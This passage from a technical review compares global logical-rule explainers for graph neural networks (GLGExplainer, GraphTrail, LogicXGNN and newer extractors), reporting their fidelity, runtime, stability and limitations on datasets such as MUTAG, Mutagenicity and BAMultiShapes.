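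GLGExplainer, by Azzolin et al., was an early attempt to turn subgraphs into a written rule. It runs PGExplainer on every graph, clusters the resulting subgraphs, and searches for a Boolean formula over the clusters that reproduces the network's predictions. Any mistakes or instability in PGExplainer's subgraphs therefore carry over into the formula.

Armgaan and colleagues found that GLGExplainer's formula varied considerably with the training split. Its clusters also mixed different kinds of subgraph. In one run on MUTAG, five subgraphs from one cluster were of four kinds, so showing the user one of them as "the concept" was misleading. On Mutagenicity, PGExplainer's published code used only training graphs that contained the expected nitro or amino groups. When Armgaan and colleagues included all the training graphs, the explanations became more varied and GLGExplainer's performance fell.

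GraphTrail starts from computation trees and does not use PGExplainer or any other single-prediction explainer. A node's computation tree records every path along which messages reach the node, and two nodes with the same tree always get the same embedding. A graph with 30 nodes has at most 30 different trees, compared with about a billion subsets of nodes.

1. List the different computation trees in the dataset.
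2. Estimate each tree's Shapley value, its average contribution to the network's predictions. Keep the highest-scoring trees, typically about 50.
3. Search for a short formula that reproduces the network's labels from the presence or absence of these trees, using AND, OR, NOT and XOR (exclusive or).
4. Show each tree to the user as the neighbourhood that most often produces it.

GraphTrail's formula gave the same label as the network for 87% of test graphs on BAMultiShapes, 82% on the small version of MUTAG, and 72% on both Mutagenicity and NCI1. GLGExplainer scored 48%, 74%, 62% and 57% on the same datasets. Choosing trees at random instead of by Shapley value lowered GraphTrail's scores on Mutagenicity and NCI1 to 55% and 54%, so the Shapley values were useful. On Mutagenicity, GraphTrail's formula included structures related to six of eight chemical groups that chemists associate with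 mutagenicity, but it gave a different label from the network for 28% of the test molecules.

A high score can also reflect a network with little logic to find. GraphTrail's formula matched one network on BAMultiShapes perfectly, but that network's accuracy was only 50%. If the network gave every graph the same label, a formula that was always true or always false would match it.

NOT and XOR let GraphTrail express rules about absence, including "exactly two of three patterns". Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot count copies of one pattern, so it cannot express "at least three nitro groups". They also point out that different neighbourhoods can produce the same computation tree. Replacing one such neighbourhood with another would change the picture the user sees but not the formula's score.

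### LogicXGNN and rules that match real graphs

Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LOGICXGNN*, object to scoring a formula on computation trees when the user sees subgraphs. Their method, LogicXGNN, describes each node by the shape of its neighbourhood and by whether each of a few important numbers in its embedding is above a threshold. Each combination that occurs in the training graphs becomes a predicate, a property that is true or false of a graph. A decision tree then learns which predicates lead to which label, and further decision trees translate the predicates into node features, such as the type of atom.

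In a small example with two classes, this produces the rule "class 1 if some node has exactly two edges, and class 0 if no node does". A subgraph could not show the second half of the rule, because it depends on the absence of such a node.

Geng and colleagues compared the methods by applying the final rules to test graphs, using the subgraphs or feature rules that a user would see. The scores give the share of graphs for which the rules and the network agree, weighted by class:

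| Dataset | GLGExplainer | GraphTrail | LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 31% | 80% | 83% |
| Mutagenicity | 39% | 66% | 81% |
| NCI1 | 10% | 60% | 74% |
| BBBP (molecules) | No rules found | 50% | 85% |
| IMDB (film collaborations) | 0% | 35% | 74% |

GraphTrail scored exactly 50% on BBBP because its subgraphs were chemically invalid and matched no molecules. Its rules described only one class, so every molecule received the other label by default, which was correct for all of one class and none of the other.

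The measure favours LogicXGNN because it counts a prediction as wrong if a graph satisfies the rules for both classes or for neither, and LogicXGNN's decision trees rule out both cases. The paper's introduction says that none of GraphTrail's subgraphs on Mutagenicity is chemically valid, but a later table lists 62% as valid.

LogicXGNN took about 10 minutes on Mutagenicity, compared with five and a half hours for GraphTrail. Geng and colleagues describe LogicXGNN as 10 to 100 times faster than existing methods, but GLGExplainer took only 12 minutes on the same dataset.

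Methods that avoid PGExplainer do not always produce stable rules. Over repeated runs on Mutagenicity, the consistency of the explanation subgraphs was 67% for LogicXGNN and 37.5% for GraphTrail, compared with 40% for GLGExplainer, which depends on PGExplainer.

LogicXGNN builds its rules from training graphs that the network classifies correctly, so it is poorly suited to explaining the network's mistakes. Its predicates record only whether a property occurs in a graph, so it too ignores how many times the property occurs. On BAMultiShapes, Geng and colleagues report recovering the complete rule, which they give as "house and wheel, or house and grid, or wheel and grid". That rule also holds for a graph with all three patterns, which Armgaan and colleagues say belongs to the other class. If they are right, the recovered rule omits the exception that makes this dataset hard.

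GraphTrail and LogicXGNN both try to find rules for whole classes, and both were tested on held-out graphs from the same datasets. A rule that matches the network on 81% of the molecules in such a test may match it much less often on molecules unlike those in the dataset.

### Newer rule extractors

In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) argue that LogicXGNN's subgraphs can include redundant details specific to individual nodes. For each prediction, they compute a minimal set of node features sufficient to preserve it, then train decision trees on these sets to obtain rules for the whole network. The rules were compact and agreed closely with the network, but the method applies to Simple Graph Convolution, a much simpler architecture than most GNNs.

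*GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) also focuses on features, and is designed to show which node features matter for each class. It measures each feature's influence on a varied set of examples, combines the results, and uses a language model to write them up as short rules. This could expose a network that relies on features and ignores structure, which PGExplainer cannot do. However, a written summary of feature importance is not a tested rule, and the language model can introduce errors.

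Another approach is to look for individual rules that hold without exception, rather than describe the whole network. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (2025) does this for networks that average their messages and predict missing facts in a database. A rule is sound if the network predicts its conclusion on every input that meets its conditions, so the guarantee also covers distributions that were not in the training data.

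On one dataset, the method found an average of 29 sound rules with no conditions. The network had learned to predict those facts whatever the input, which makes no sense. On another dataset, which its creators had filled with the consequences of simple rules, the method found almost no sound rules of the simple kind it searched for. The network had either not learned the intended rules or learned them with exceptions.
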